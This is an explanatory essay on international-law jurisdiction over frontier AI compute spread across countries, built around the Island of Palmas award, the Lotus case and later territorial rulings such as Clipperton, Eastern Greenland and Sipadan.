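# Island of Palmas and the regulation of frontier AI compute spread over several countries

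## Frontier AI compute and the legal meaning of jurisdiction

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce rules for people, property and conduct. A state has jurisdiction primarily over what is inside its borders. This principle is harder to apply to frontier AI, the most capable current AI models. Companies train and run these models on compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres, and the land, machines and firms behind a single model can be spread over half a dozen countries.

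Under the Palmas test in international law, a disputed territory belongs to the state that has openly, continuously and without challenge acted as its government. The test comes from a 1928 award in which the arbitrator Max Huber gave Palmas, a small island between the Philippines and what is now Indonesia, to the Netherlands, which had governed it in this way. He rejected the claim of the United States, which rested on discovery, treaty and nearness. Whether the test can also identify the state that governs a data centre depends on what the rival states are claiming, and in disputes over AI compute they seldom claim the land.

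### The layers of a frontier model

In a hypothetical case, a French company trains a model in a Norwegian data centre. A Japanese property fund owns the building, a Canadian firm runs it, and the chips are of American design. After training, a copy of the weights (the learned numbers needed to run the model) sits on servers in Singapore, and most of the paying users live in Brazil. Each part of this arrangement can come under a different state, and each gives that state a different way to act.

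Norway, as the host state where the data centre stands, has the most direct powers. It can refuse a grid connection or a water permit, cut the power, send in inspectors or seize the machines. The developer cannot easily move a training run elsewhere. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, describes training as one tightly synchronised computation across thousands of chips, at sites that draw tens to hundreds of megawatts and often need liquid cooling. He rates the portability of training as low and that of inference (running a finished model for its users) as medium. A threat to cut the power is therefore most effective during training, unless the developer has spread the run over several sites and each host state controls only part of it.

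Japan has less control over the building. It could order the fund, as a Japanese company, to end the lease, but a Norwegian court would probably decide whether the tenant had to leave.

The United States is the supplier state. Its technology is in the chips, and it can refuse to license their export. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes going further by letting countries and companies buy the latest chips only if they accept oversight.

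 A refused licence has one obvious limit, which is that it stops the next shipment and leaves the chips already in the hall running.

One way around that limit is through the operator, here the Canadian firm that runs the data centre. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, point out that operators can keep records, check AI companies' promises about how they use compute, and enforce rules on hardware that is already in place. Canada, as the operator's home state, could order it to report or disconnect a customer. France, as the developer's home state, can impose duties on the developer itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sorts the usual proposals into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, informing it about physical and cyber security, reporting large data centres and large foreign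 cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests.

The weights are the hardest layer to control because they are a file and can easily be copied. Singapore can seize the server that holds a copy, but this gives it no control over other copies. France can forbid its company to send the weights abroad, but the order helps only if the company receives it before sending them.

Brazil is a market state, one that regulates a model because people use it there. It can bar the product, fine the seller or set conditions for sale. Developers already sort their users by country. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's list of supported countries and the regional versions of its models available through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, where the developer and the operator are different companies.

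It is harder to say how often the layers fall under different countries' jurisdiction. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) estimates that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific host over 90% of the projected capacity of leading firms' AI data centres. Ownership is even more concentrated. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value of those with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5% by value.

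These figures are rough. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building, and use money as a proxy for computing power. The operator is also unknown for projects worth 36% of the total. Excluding those projects raises the American share to about three quarters, but that may be too high, because a famous American cloud company is easier to identify in press reports than a small local one. Even with a wide margin of error, a foreign firm may well run a data centre that a government pays for on its own soil.

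### Making rules and compelling obedience

Lawyers divide jurisdiction by what the state is doing. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for persons, things or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel obedience, by inspection, seizure or arrest. Most textbooks add a third kind, the authority of courts to decide cases. The United Nations International Law Commission is a body of experts that works on codifying international law. According to an annex to its 2006 report, the limits on prescribing and enforcing differ because a rule that reaches abroad intrudes less on another state than an official who acts there. Officials need the consent of any foreign state where they act. When Israeli agents kidnapped the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, they broke this rule, whether or not Israel had the right to try him.

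So France may require its company to open the Norwegian hall to inspection and may fine the company in Paris if it refuses, but France may not send its own inspectors to the hall unless Norway agrees. It is less clear whether France may order the company to hand over in Paris records that it keeps in Norway, because the handover would take place in France but the records are held abroad.

To make a rule that reaches abroad, a state needs some link with the matter. The accepted grounds, largely as the Commission's annex defines them, fit the invented case like this:

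| Ground | The link | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Persons, property or conduct inside the state's borders | Norway, over the data centre; Singapore, over the server with the weights |
| Effects | Foreigners' conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside the state | Brazil, over harm the model does there |
| Nationality | What the state's own citizens and companies do, wherever they do it | France, over the developer; Canada, over the operator |
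| Protection of the state | A threat from abroad to fundamental national interests, such as security | The United States, if someone abroad uses the model to attack its networks |
| Universality | Certain international crimes, whoever commits them and wherever | Nobody, for ordinary training or sale |

Some states also claim jurisdiction when a crime abroad injures one of their nationals. This ground was once contested but now meets less resistance, as does jurisdiction based on effects. American courts have relied on the effects ground in competition law for decades, though in criminal law it remains more controversial than territory or nationality.

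The table does not list a chip's origin as a ground for jurisdiction. A supplier state that wants to control its chips after delivery has to rely on another ground, such as national security or the nationality of a company involved, or argue that the list is not exhaustive. That last argument has some support. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, examines the latest edition of an influential American summary of foreign relations law, which treats the familiar grounds as examples of one underlying requirement, a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. This requirement leaves room for new links if enough states come to accept them, but it also leaves considerable doubt about old ones. Ryngaert asks whether a dollar payment between foreigners has a genuine connection with the United States merely because it clears through an American bank account,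 and a claim based on one American component in a foreign machine raises much the same question.

The law has no rule for choosing among states that all have a good link. The previous edition of the American summary held that international law forbids a state to apply its rules abroad where that would be unreasonable, after weighing the interests of the other states concerned. The new edition no longer treats this as a rule of international law, because states do not act as if they were obliged to weigh each other's interests. Ryngaert agrees that there is too little state practice to support such a rule, but thinks broader principles, including non-intervention and proportionality, still restrain states somewhat. Courts have not been very restrained. In 1993, for example, the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers that British law already regulated.

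### The *Lotus* case

Much of this goes back to *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), which arose from a collision at sea. Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* ran into the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* off the island of Lesbos, in waters that belonged to no state. The collier broke in two and eight Turks died. The *Lotus* picked up survivors and went on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, a Frenchman named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him and the Turkish captain, and a court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice.

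France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless some rule forbade it. The judges split six to six, and the President's casting vote decided for Turkey. The President was Max Huber, who gave his award on Palmas seven months later. (The split makes the ruling look shakier than it was, since one of the six dissenters, the American judge John Bassett Moore, objected only to the particular article of the Turkish penal code involved.)

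The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. The Court gave states much more freedom within their own territory, where they have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and use their courts for events abroad unless a specific rule forbids it. France had to show such a rule and could not. The Court treated a ship on the high seas like the territory of its flag state, so Demons's alleged negligence counted as taking place in France and the deaths in Turkey. Both states could prosecute the whole incident.

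An aside in the *Lotus* judgment matters a good deal for data centres. Turkey could try Demons because he had come ashore, but the Court observed that a warship at the scene could not lawfully have sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence.

The prohibition on enforcing abroad is still good law, and hardly anyone disputes it. The permissive half of *Lotus* is more contested. The Dutch judge Bernard Loder, in dissent, complained that it let states do anything that no treaty or custom forbade. States later reversed the result for collisions in treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982, according to the legal scholar Serdy (2026), who still thinks the Court decided correctly on the law of its day. Three judges in the International Court of Justice's *Arrest Warrant* (2002) case called the famous passage "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations". But they also saw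 states moving towards grounds of jurisdiction other than territory, and noted that the United States had embraced jurisdiction based on effects, as had the European Union with some qualifications. *Might contain traces of Lotus* (2023) finds that two recent rulings on ships, *Norstar* and *Enrica Lexie*, still rely heavily on the case.

A state today seems to have to show a link to what it regulates, whereas the *Lotus* judgment would have let it act unless a rule prohibited it. The Court did not need that broad statement to reach its result, because the deaths on the Turkish ship were a sufficient link. Host states, home states and market states all have a familiar kind of link to AI compute, so the change mainly affects the supplier state, which would have had more freedom to regulate under the older rule.

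### Owning a place and regulating what happens there

Territorial sovereignty is the right to exercise the functions of a state in a place to the exclusion of every other state. Title is the legal ground for that right, such as a treaty, a cession or long unchallenged government. Apart from rare arrangements for joint rule, only one state can hold title to a place, so the arbitrator had to decide whether Palmas was Dutch or American. But several states can have authority to make rules about the same activity. Norway's sovereignty over the ground under the data centre does not limit France's right to regulate the French company, or Brazil's right to set terms for the product it sells there. The *Lotus* judgment holds that the territorial character of criminal law "by no means coincides with territorial sovereignty".

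Jurisdiction to enforce is closer to title than jurisdiction to make rules is, since it normally stops at the border and only one state has it in any given place. But nobody doubts which state owns the territory where a data centre stands, so the Palmas test rarely has a dispute to decide. The disputes are about rules, and two or more states can validly apply their rules to the same activity. Anyone applying Huber's reasoning to AI compute has to explain why a method for finding a single owner should settle a question that may have several correct answers.

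A state may also be able to make a rule without being able to enforce it. Richardson and colleagues note that a claim of jurisdiction gives a government real control over a data centre only if it has the power to enforce, the company cooperates, or other states have agreed to help. The Palmas test is commonly called the "effective control" test, which badly obscures this distinction. Lawyers use the same phrase to ask whether a state is responsible for an armed group's actions and whether an army occupies foreign land, and company lawyers have their own tests of who controls a firm. None of these tests determines who owns territory, so passing one does not mean that a state has passed the Palmas test.

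## The Island of Palmas award of 1928

The two governments asked Huber only whether the island of Palmas, in its entirety, belonged to the United States or to the Netherlands. They agreed on the wording of the question in January 1925 and took it to the Permanent Court of Arbitration at The Hague. Despite its name, the Permanent Court is an office with a list of arbitrators, and it is separate from the court that decided *Lotus*. Huber sat alone and held no hearings. He worked from written pleadings, old treaties and many maps, and issued his award on 4 April 1928 in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Island of Palmas Case (U.S. v. Netherlands)* (1928).

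Palmas, which the Dutch called Miangas, is an isolated island about fifty miles south-east of Cape San Agustín in the southern Philippines, roughly halfway between the cape and the nearest islands of the Dutch East Indies. It was permanently inhabited. General Leonard Wood, the American governor of the Moro Province, visited on 21 January 1906 and was surprised to find the Dutch flag flying on the beach and on the boat that came out to meet him. The dispute that followed lasted more than twenty years, according to Versfelt's 1933 book about it.

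### The American claim

Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States in the Treaty of Paris of 10 December 1898, which ended their war. The treaty defined the archipelago by lines on a map, and Palmas lay inside them. But Spain could cede only what it owned. The United States had accepted this in 1900, during an argument with Spain about two other islands, when the Secretary of State said the only question was "Was it Spain's to give?" Huber therefore had to establish who owned Palmas when the treaty took effect. This was the critical date, the moment at which a tribunal assesses the parties' rights. It disregards what either party did later to improve its claim.

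The United States argued that Spanish explorers had discovered Palmas, that the Netherlands had recognised Spain's rights in the Treaty of Münster of 1648, and that the island belonged geographically to the Philippines. In its view, nothing had ended Spain's title since then, so it did not need to show that Spain had ever governed the island.

This helped the Americans, because they could not show that Spain had exercised dominion over Palmas. Spain told them that it had found no precise record of any act of dominion there, and a search of the Spanish archives in American hands found nothing either. In 1919 some islanders told two American visitors that Spanish gunboats used to call and that Spain had collected a tax. Huber gave these statements no weight because no document supported them and the islanders had made them thirteen years after the dispute began.

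#### Discovery

Huber accepted, for the purposes of the case, that any title from discovery belonged to Spain. The expedition of García de Loaísa seems to have seen the island in October 1526, but the surviving reports mention only a sighting. Huber noticed that Palmas is a European name that refers to the vegetation, which suggested to him that the sailors either had not landed or had found nobody there to tell them the island's name.

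Both governments agreed that a tribunal must judge an old act by the law in force when it took place. Huber therefore asked what legal effect merely sighting land had in the early sixteenth century, and he worked through two possible answers.

Huber assumed, despite his doubts, the view most favourable to the United States, which was that seeing new land gave full sovereignty over it. He then asked whether that sovereignty still existed in 1898. Under a rule he added himself, the law of the time governs how a state acquires a right, but the right survives only if the state keeps meeting the conditions that later law imposes. By the nineteenth century international law required occupation to be effective, meaning that the occupying state had to offer certain guarantees to other states and their nationals. Spain had done nothing on Palmas that could meet this requirement, and discovery alone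 could no longer prove sovereignty, even if it had been enough in 1526.

The other answer was that discovery had only ever given an inchoate title, an incomplete claim that lapses or loses to a rival claim unless the discoverer actually governs the land. On this view the discoverer had a reasonable time to occupy the land, and Spain had had 372 years to do so.

Elias (1980), in *The Doctrine of Intertemporal Law*, suspects that Huber was unsure which answer was right. Huber did not need to choose, because under either answer Spain had at most an inchoate title by 1898, and such a title could not prevail over another state's continuous and peaceful government of the island.

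Lawyers call the rule about changing law the intertemporal rule. Gussen (2025), in *Ratio Evolutionis*, calls its two halves the contemporaneity principle (judge an act by the law of its day) and the evolutionary principle (a continuing right must keep meeting the law's requirements as they change). Huber defended the evolutionary principle partly on practical grounds. Without it, a state could keep all others out of territory that had no effective government, relying on a kind of claim that the law no longer recognised. He also thought it odd to require effective government when a state acquires a territory but not afterwards.

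#### Treaty and nearness

The Treaty of Münster did not help the United States, because it set no frontiers. It left Spain and the Netherlands with the places in the East Indies that each held and possessed, and Huber did not think a state possessed an island merely because its sailors had seen it from a ship. Spain might have held Palmas indirectly in 1648, through a native state called Tabukan, but nobody proved it. The Dutch drove the Spanish out of Tabukan in 1677 and may have broken the treaty by doing so. Huber thought that any breach no longer mattered, because the two countries made a new peace at Utrecht in 1714 and accepted each other's possessions as they then stood.

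Huber rejected the argument from nearness, which lawyers call contiguity. He found no rule of international law that gives an island outside territorial waters to the state with the nearest large piece of land. Governments had invoked or denied the idea as it suited them. It was also too vague to apply in an archipelago, where groups of islands have no clear boundaries, and Palmas lay about halfway between the two claimants' undisputed territory. Above all, it would have let a state exclude others from a place where it did nothing itself.

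Huber left nearness a small role in agreements between states to divide islands and in decisions by bodies that do not have to decide according to law. He also accepted that a state can take possession of a group of islands without landing on each one. But over the following years its government has to exercise authority throughout the group, and Huber expected this to leave some trace on an inhabited island with regular boat traffic.

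The Americans also relied heavily on maps, which Huber treated with suspicion. He had good reason to distrust the American ones. A map that the US Bureau of Insular Affairs published in 1902 showed an island near Palmas called Mata, which almost certainly did not exist.

### The Dutch claim and the East India Company

The Dutch case began with contracts that the Dutch East India Company, a trading company that also ran colonies, made in 1677 with native princes on Sangihe, a larger island south of Palmas. The Company and later the Dutch state renewed these contracts several times, up to 1899. Each prince held his land as a vassal of the Dutch. The contract of 1677 required him to keep out foreigners, particularly Spaniards, and to tolerate no religion except Dutch Protestantism. The contract of 1885 put foreigners under Dutch jurisdiction, made Dutch colonial money legal tender, and required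 the prince to suppress piracy and slavery and to help the shipwrecked. According to the Netherlands, Palmas belonged first to the principality of Tabukan and later to that of Taruna.

The United States objected that a company could not acquire territory for the Netherlands. Huber held that international law must treat the Company's acts in the region as acts of the Dutch state. From the end of the sixteenth century until the nineteenth, European states gave chartered companies public powers to acquire and administer colonies. The Company's 1602 charter allowed it to conclude agreements, including political ones. Spain, through which the United States claimed the island, had accepted as much at Münster, since the peace extended to the princes and peoples with whom the Dutch companies had made alliances in the state's name.

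Huber limited the point. For any private company, a tribunal has to ask whether each contract was an ordinary commercial transaction or an act of public administration. If the Company had only bought spices on Sangihe, its presence would have given the Netherlands no territory, however large its warehouses. Its acts counted because the state had delegated public authority to it.

The contracts were also not enough to win the case. Nobody disputed Dutch rule over Sangihe, but that did not prove Dutch rule over Palmas, just as Spanish rule over Mindanao did not prove that Palmas was Spanish. The Netherlands had to show that it had exercised state authority "precisely in relation to the disputed territory".

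### Eighty-eight taxpayers

Huber first had to establish which island the Dutch papers described. The names in them included Melangis, Miangas, Mianguis and more than a dozen others, and the Americans argued that some of the papers referred to a different place. Huber relied largely on a map that a Dutch official drew for administrative use in 1886. The map placed the island some distance too far south and east, but the best modern chart showed no other island in that area.

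The early evidence in the Permanent Court of Arbitration award is sparse. In December 1700 a Dutch ship, the *Larycque*, landed a party on an island where the inhabitants raised the Dutch East India Company's flag. Only a second-hand report of the landing survives, and the recorded latitudes fit another group of islands somewhat better, so Huber, the arbitrator, found only "a great probability" that the island was Palmas. In 1701 Dutch rules on criminal justice, which banned vendettas and reserved the death penalty to the Company, expressly covered an island called "Meamgy". In 1726 the Dutch had to decide which of two princes ruled eighty people who had arrived from Meamgy.

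After that, the file contains nothing specific to Palmas until a Dutch report mentions it in 1825. The Netherlands asked Huber to presume that its sovereignty had lasted through the gap, as some systems of private law would. He refused, but then remarked that there was no reason to suppose the connection had ceased in the meantime, which comes close to presuming that it had continued.

The nineteenth-century evidence is better but starts late. In November 1895 the Resident of Menado, the senior Dutch official for the area, visited Palmas and believed he was the first colonial official to go there. The islanders told him that no ship had called before and that no European had ever been there. The Netherlands, which claimed to have governed the island for two centuries, had apparently sent no official there within living memory.

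The Dutch had, however, taxed the islanders. Elderly witnesses remembered sending yearly presents to the prince of Taruna, who in return owed them help in times of distress. Under the contract of 1885, the Dutch replaced this tribute of mats and rice with a tax of one florin for each man over eighteen. A Dutch table lists 88 taxpayers on the island, so the total was 88 florins. The islanders raised it by selling their products on the larger islands. The Dutch also appointed a headman in 1889, and in November 1896 they gave the island's chief a Dutch coat of arms and explained to him what it meant.

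The Dutch warship *Edi* visited the island in June and September 1898. It was patrolling the area during the war between Spain and the United States, with orders to uphold Dutch neutrality if necessary. Its crew found the coat of arms in good condition. Lawyers now call acts of this kind *effectivités*, meaning acts of government, such as taxing or policing, that a state offers as evidence of sovereignty over a place.

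Much of the strongest evidence dates from the last few years before the critical date. Huber saw in it a gradual "intensification of State control" of the sort he expected in a remote colony. In another case, this timing might suggest a state hurrying to strengthen its claim, but nobody disputed the island until 1906, so the Dutch had no evident reason to do so. Huber disregarded everything after 1906 and used events between 1898 and 1906, including Dutch relief after a typhoon in 1904, only as evidence about the years before 1898.

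Spain had almost no evidence to counter this, and the one story about a Spanish official hurt its case. According to a missionary's letter of 1895, a Spanish naval commander had tried to make the chief of Palmas take a Spanish flag while the chief was in Mindanao on business, but the chief refused. Huber reasoned that Spain would have responded to the refusal if it had believed the island was Spanish.

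### The conditions for title by display

Huber's central proposition was that the "continuous and peaceful display of territorial sovereignty" is as good as a title. He discussed its conditions at several points in the award, and they come to the following:

| Condition | What Huber required | What the Netherlands could show |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of a state | Public functions, which the state may perform itself or through a vassal or chartered company | Taxation, criminal law, appointment of headmen |
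| In the disputed place | Acts that concern this territory and not only its neighbours | Documents and visits that identified Palmas well enough |
| Continuous | As much activity as the place calls for, with allowance for gaps | Scattered acts from 1700, more frequent after 1850 |
| Peaceful | No challenge from other states | No recorded protest between 1666 and 1906 |
| Open | Public conduct of the kind usual in such a territory | Flags, a coat of arms, naval visits |
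| In the state's own right | Government as sovereign, and not by another state's permission | Contracts that made the Dutch overlords |
| In time | Display that existed by the critical date and had lasted long enough for a rival to find out | The tax and the other acts of the years before 1898 |

How continuously a state must exercise sovereignty depends on the place. No state can be active everywhere at every moment, so Huber did not expect frequent acts of government on a small and distant island, though a busy port would have required far more. "Peaceful" referred to relations with other states, not to how the Dutch treated the inhabitants.

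It is harder to accept on these facts that the requirement of openness was met. For most of the period the evidence consisted of contracts, reports and tax lists in Dutch files, which Spanish officials had no obvious way to read. Huber answered that a state could hardly govern an inhabited territory in secret for long. He added that the Netherlands had no duty to notify anyone, because the colonial powers' 1885 rule on notification applied only to Africa. He set no minimum period, and required only that a state that thought it owned the island had a reasonable chance to discover that someone else was governing it.

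Spain had never protested against Dutch rule, and Huber treated this as acquiescence, because a state in Spain's position could have been expected to object. The United States made a similar argument about Dutch silence. It had sent the Treaty of Paris to the Dutch government in February 1899, and the Dutch had made no reservation about the boundaries the treaty set. Huber did not treat this silence the same way. He thought it might affect a state that had only an inchoate title, but that a state already governing a territory does not lose it by failing to object to a treaty between two others. A state therefore risks more by not protesting when another state governs territory it claims than by not protesting a treaty.

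#### The duty that goes with sovereignty

These conditions reflect Huber's view that a state's exclusive right to govern its territory carries a duty to protect the rights of other states there, including the rights of their nationals. In his view, sovereignty divides the world among states so that people everywhere have at least a minimum of legal protection, which a state that is never present cannot provide.

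Huber contrasted this with private property. Within a country, courts and police can protect an absent owner whose land lies unused, although the owner may eventually lose it to a long-standing possessor. States have no government above them to protect their territory in the same way. He also pointed out that the US Supreme Court had applied the same principle between American states in *Indiana v. Kentucky* (1890), when it accepted long possession as a good title.

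The duty explains why nearness and an old discovery were not enough to establish sovereignty, but Huber did not make it a separate test. He never asked whether the Dutch had protected a foreigner on Palmas. The *Edi*'s neutrality patrols are the closest evidence of such protection. The Netherlands had to prove that it governed the island, and Huber assumed that a state which governs a place can protect the people there.

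### The fallback: comparing two weak claims

Huber thought that the Netherlands had proved its sovereignty, but he gave a second argument for the same result in case a reader disagreed. This argument assumed that the Dutch evidence was insufficient and that neither state had established a full title. Even then, the agreement of 1925 required him to end the dispute by giving the whole island to one of them, so he would have to decide which of two weak claims was stronger.

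For this purpose he relied only on evidence that certainly concerned Palmas: the visits of the Dutch ships in 1895 and 1898, and General Wood's own report of 1906. This evidence showed that the Dutch had at least begun to govern, which gave the Netherlands an inchoate title too. Huber ranked that title above any claim based on proximity and above Spain's inchoate title from discovery, which Spain had left incomplete for centuries. The existing arrangement had given the inhabitants and other states "a certain guarantee for the respect of their rights", whereas Spain's interest had never taken concrete form. The Treaty of Paris could not take away the Dutch claim because the Netherlands was not a party to it.

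The Permanent Court of Arbitration's short online summary, *Island of Palmas (or Miangas) (The Netherlands / The United States of America)*, gives this comparison as the ground of the decision. That makes the award look more modest than it is, since Huber offered the comparison only "for argument's sake". Still, this fallback is the safer part of his reasoning, because it relies on neither the doubtful landing of 1700 nor the century after 1726, for which records are missing. It also depends more heavily on the question he had to answer, because a tribunal that could divide the island, or declare that it belonged to neither side, would not need to choose between two incomplete claims.

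### The objection about changing law

The rule that a right must continue to meet the law's requirements as they change drew criticism at once. In a 1928 article, the American lawyer Philip Jessup imagined a state that takes a barren island from a defeated enemy under a peace treaty and holds it for two hundred years without using it. Meanwhile, the law changes to forbid states from gaining territory by war. On Huber's reasoning, Jessup argued, the state would lose the island unless it could find a new basis for its title. Every government would have to keep checking whether the latest change in the law had ended its title to part of its territory.

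Huber's decision is narrower than the wording that invites this objection. The change that damaged Spain's claim concerned what a state must do to keep territory, and Spain could have met the new requirement by occasionally sending an official to Palmas. Jessup's imaginary change concerns how a state may acquire territory, and a state could not meet it by governing well afterwards. Huber also required very little activity in remote places, and he accepted that neighbours can fix a boundary by treaty even through country that neither really governs. He hardly needed the rule, because Spain lost to a rival that was governing the island, and he held that such a rival may prevail even over an older and complete title.

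The debate has continued, and Elias lists contributions by leading international lawyers such as Hersch Lauterpacht, Robert Jennings and Ian Brownlie. According to the *Separate opinion of Judge Al-Khasawneh* (2002), combining a fixed rule with a moving one caused so much confusion that the drafters of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gave up and left the subject out.

Some writers now want to use the part that Jessup disliked. Gussen argues that it put colonial titles under growing pressure as international law came to recognise self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status. He also claims that the whole intertemporal rule rests on that right. The award gives this claim little support, since the wishes of the people of Palmas play no part in Huber's reasoning. Manuel Gruber raises a modern form of Jessup's objection, a practical one, in a 2019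 article that Gussen quotes. He warns that it would be "inappropriate and dangerous" for courts to void borders retroactively merely because they had reassessed the principle.

### The objection about native rulers

Huber's treatment of the princes of Sangihe is much harder to defend today. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration award, he held that their contracts with the Dutch were not treaties, because international law did not recognise their peoples as members of the community of nations. He described such a contract as "rather a form of internal organisation of a colonial territory". It could not create a title by itself, but the law might have to take it into account, since the prince and the colonial government together might perform all the functions of a state. On this reasoning, the prince's acts could support only the Dutch claim, never one of his own, and the mats and rice that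 the people of Palmas sent to Taruna counted as evidence of Dutch sovereignty.

Al-Khasawneh, a Jordanian judge at the International Court of Justice, called Huber's analysis "clearly wrong" in a dispute between Cameroon and Nigeria over the Bakassi peninsula. The peninsula's rulers had accepted British protection in 1884, and Britain ceded their land to Germany in 1913. In Al-Khasawneh's view, Huber confused weakness with inferior legal status, since a ruler who signs an unequal agreement under pressure still has the capacity to sign it. He also thought Huber generalised about all such agreements without regard to their terms. Europe had protected principalities too, and nobody thought their protectors could dispose of them at will.

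The practice of the colonial powers did not consistently support Huber either. The British Foreign Office held in 1885 that a protectorate involved no direct assumption of territorial sovereignty. English courts granted sovereign immunity to the Sultan of Johore, who ruled in the same part of the world as the Sangihe princes. Al-Khasawneh observed that it is hard to see how a ruler could have that immunity if he had lost sovereignty over his territory.

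A second judge in the Bakassi case, Rezek, attacked the general doctrine without mentioning Huber. In *Declaration de M. le juge Rezek*, he found it flimsy and morally inadmissible to deny that agreements with organised indigenous communities were treaties. He asked by what "mysterious divine right" Britain had set itself up as the protecting state if the agreement of 1884 had no legal force. He also pointed out that until 1871 the United States regarded its agreements with indigenous nations as treaties and recognised those nations as foreign.

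In Huber's defence, he was less sweeping than his critics suggest, because he held that a tribunal must examine in each case whether colonial overlordship was effective or "essentially fictitious". The Sangihe contracts also went much further than the Bakassi agreement, in which the local rulers only promised not to deal with other powers without British consent. The princes were not parties to the arbitration, and treating their contracts as full treaties would not have helped the United States, because Spain had no contract covering Palmas.

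This defence justifies the result between the two colonial powers, but not Huber's reasoning. His account of native rulers would be a poor authority against a local ruler or people claiming the island for themselves, and no such claim was before him. Al-Khasawneh still voted for Cameroon, reasoning that the rulers of Bakassi had not protested against the cession of 1913 and that Nigeria had later accepted Cameroon's sovereignty.

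Many people know the Palmas test as "effective control", but the award does not use those words. Huber wrote of "effective occupation", "effective sovereignty" and, once, the growth of "State control", but his usual phrase was the display of state authority. The difference matters here because the Netherlands had little physical control of Palmas, with no garrison there and hardly any visits by officials. The Netherlands won because it had openly taxed and administered the island as part of its own territory, and because no other state had done the same or objected.

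## Later rulings on how much control is enough

The Netherlands won Palmas with evidence of an 88-florin tax, a coat of arms and a few naval visits. Within five years, two other tribunals accepted even less evidence of control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) later heard harder cases, in which one state governed land that belonged to another, and it has usually ruled for the owner.

### Clipperton and Eastern Greenland

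Clipperton is an uninhabited coral atoll in the Pacific, south-west of Mexico. A French officer, Victor Le Coat de Kervéguen, proclaimed it French in November 1858. He could not land, according to the encyclopedia entry *Clipperton Island*, but according to Quimbee's summary for law students, *Sovereignty Over Clipperton Island (France v. Mexico)*, the French landed and left no sign of sovereignty. France then did almost nothing there for nearly forty years. In 1897 a French warship found three men collecting guano there for a San Francisco company, and the men raised an American flag when they saw the ship. The United States said it had no claim to the atoll. About a month after the French visit, a Mexican ship arrived and raised Mexico's flag, and Mexico kept a garrison there until 1917.

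King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy, as arbitrator, awarded Clipperton to France in 1931. He held that a state claiming new land normally has to set up an organisation there that can enforce its laws. If the land is uninhabited, however, the state can take full possession as soon as it appears there and no one disputes its control. He therefore found that France had owned the atoll since 1858, had never meant to give it up, and still owned it when Mexico had a garrison there.

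This is hard to reconcile with Huber's treatment of Spain, which lost Palmas because it never governed the island after discovering it. The best explanation is probably that Clipperton had no inhabitants to govern and France had no rival there before 1897.

The dispute over Greenland began on 10 July 1931, when Norway proclaimed that it had occupied part of the island's east coast. Denmark, which claimed all of Greenland, took the matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice two days later. Most Danish settlements were on the west coast, so Denmark relied heavily on laws and concessions that covered Greenland as a whole. The Court ruled for Denmark in *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), borrowing openly from Palmas. Roque's *Palmas Arbitration Revisited* quotes the passage in which the Court described the Danish claim in Huber's words. The same passage made Denmark's task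 easier, because it had to prove its sovereignty only for the period just before the Norwegian proclamation, not for all the centuries it had claimed.

The Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state claiming territory through continued display of authority must have "the intention and will to act as sovereign" and must actually exercise or display some authority. The first requirement excludes things a state does there for other reasons, such as charting a reef or chasing pirates. The Court added that a tribunal must consider how far any other state claims the same territory.

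The Court then remarked that tribunals had often been content with very little actual government, especially in thinly populated country. Cavell, a historian at Canada's foreign ministry, notes that writers frequently cite the judgment for the principle that claims to polar regions require relatively little government. But the Court added the condition that the other state could not show a better claim. A few laws and concessions were enough against Norway, which had only just arrived, but might not have been enough against a state that had governed the coast for a century.

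### Turtle eggs on Sipadan

Ligitan and Sipadan are two very small islands off the north-east coast of Borneo. Indonesia claimed them under an 1891 boundary treaty between Britain and the Netherlands. Malaysia relied on a series of transfers from the Sultan of Sulu through Spain, the United States and Britain. The ICJ (2002) found that neither state had a title by treaty, so it decided the case on their acts of government. It looked mainly at the years before 1969, when the two states first made conflicting claims, and counted only acts that clearly concerned these two islands.

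Malaysia's evidence was modest. In 1917 the authorities of British North Borneo, whose rights Malaysia later inherited, passed an ordinance to limit turtle capture and egg collection. It set up a licensing system, and Sipadan was listed as part of a reserve for native collectors. Officials settled disputes over the eggs, and in 1954 one issued a turtle licence that named both islands. The authorities also made Sipadan a bird sanctuary in 1933 and built a lighthouse on each island in the early 1960s. Lighthouses normally prove little about sovereignty, since states build them to keep ships safe, but the Court was willing to give them some weight on islands this small.

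Indonesia's main evidence was the 1921 voyage of a Dutch destroyer, the *Lynx*, which sent an armed boat to Sipadan and flew a seaplane over Ligitan. The ship was hunting pirates in a joint operation with the British, and the ICJ could not infer from the commander's report that the Dutch navy thought the islands were Dutch. Indonesia also pointed out that its fishermen had traditionally worked the surrounding waters, but the Court held that private persons' acts count only if done under official regulations or government authority. Huber had similarly distinguished the East India Company's public acts from its trade.

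Indonesia's better argument was that the British rules on turtle eggs were an exercise of "personal rather than territorial jurisdiction", meaning that Britain had regulated the people who collected eggs and not the islands. The Court rejected this because the measures applied to named territory. If the ordinance had limited how many eggs British subjects could take wherever they went, Indonesia might well have been right.

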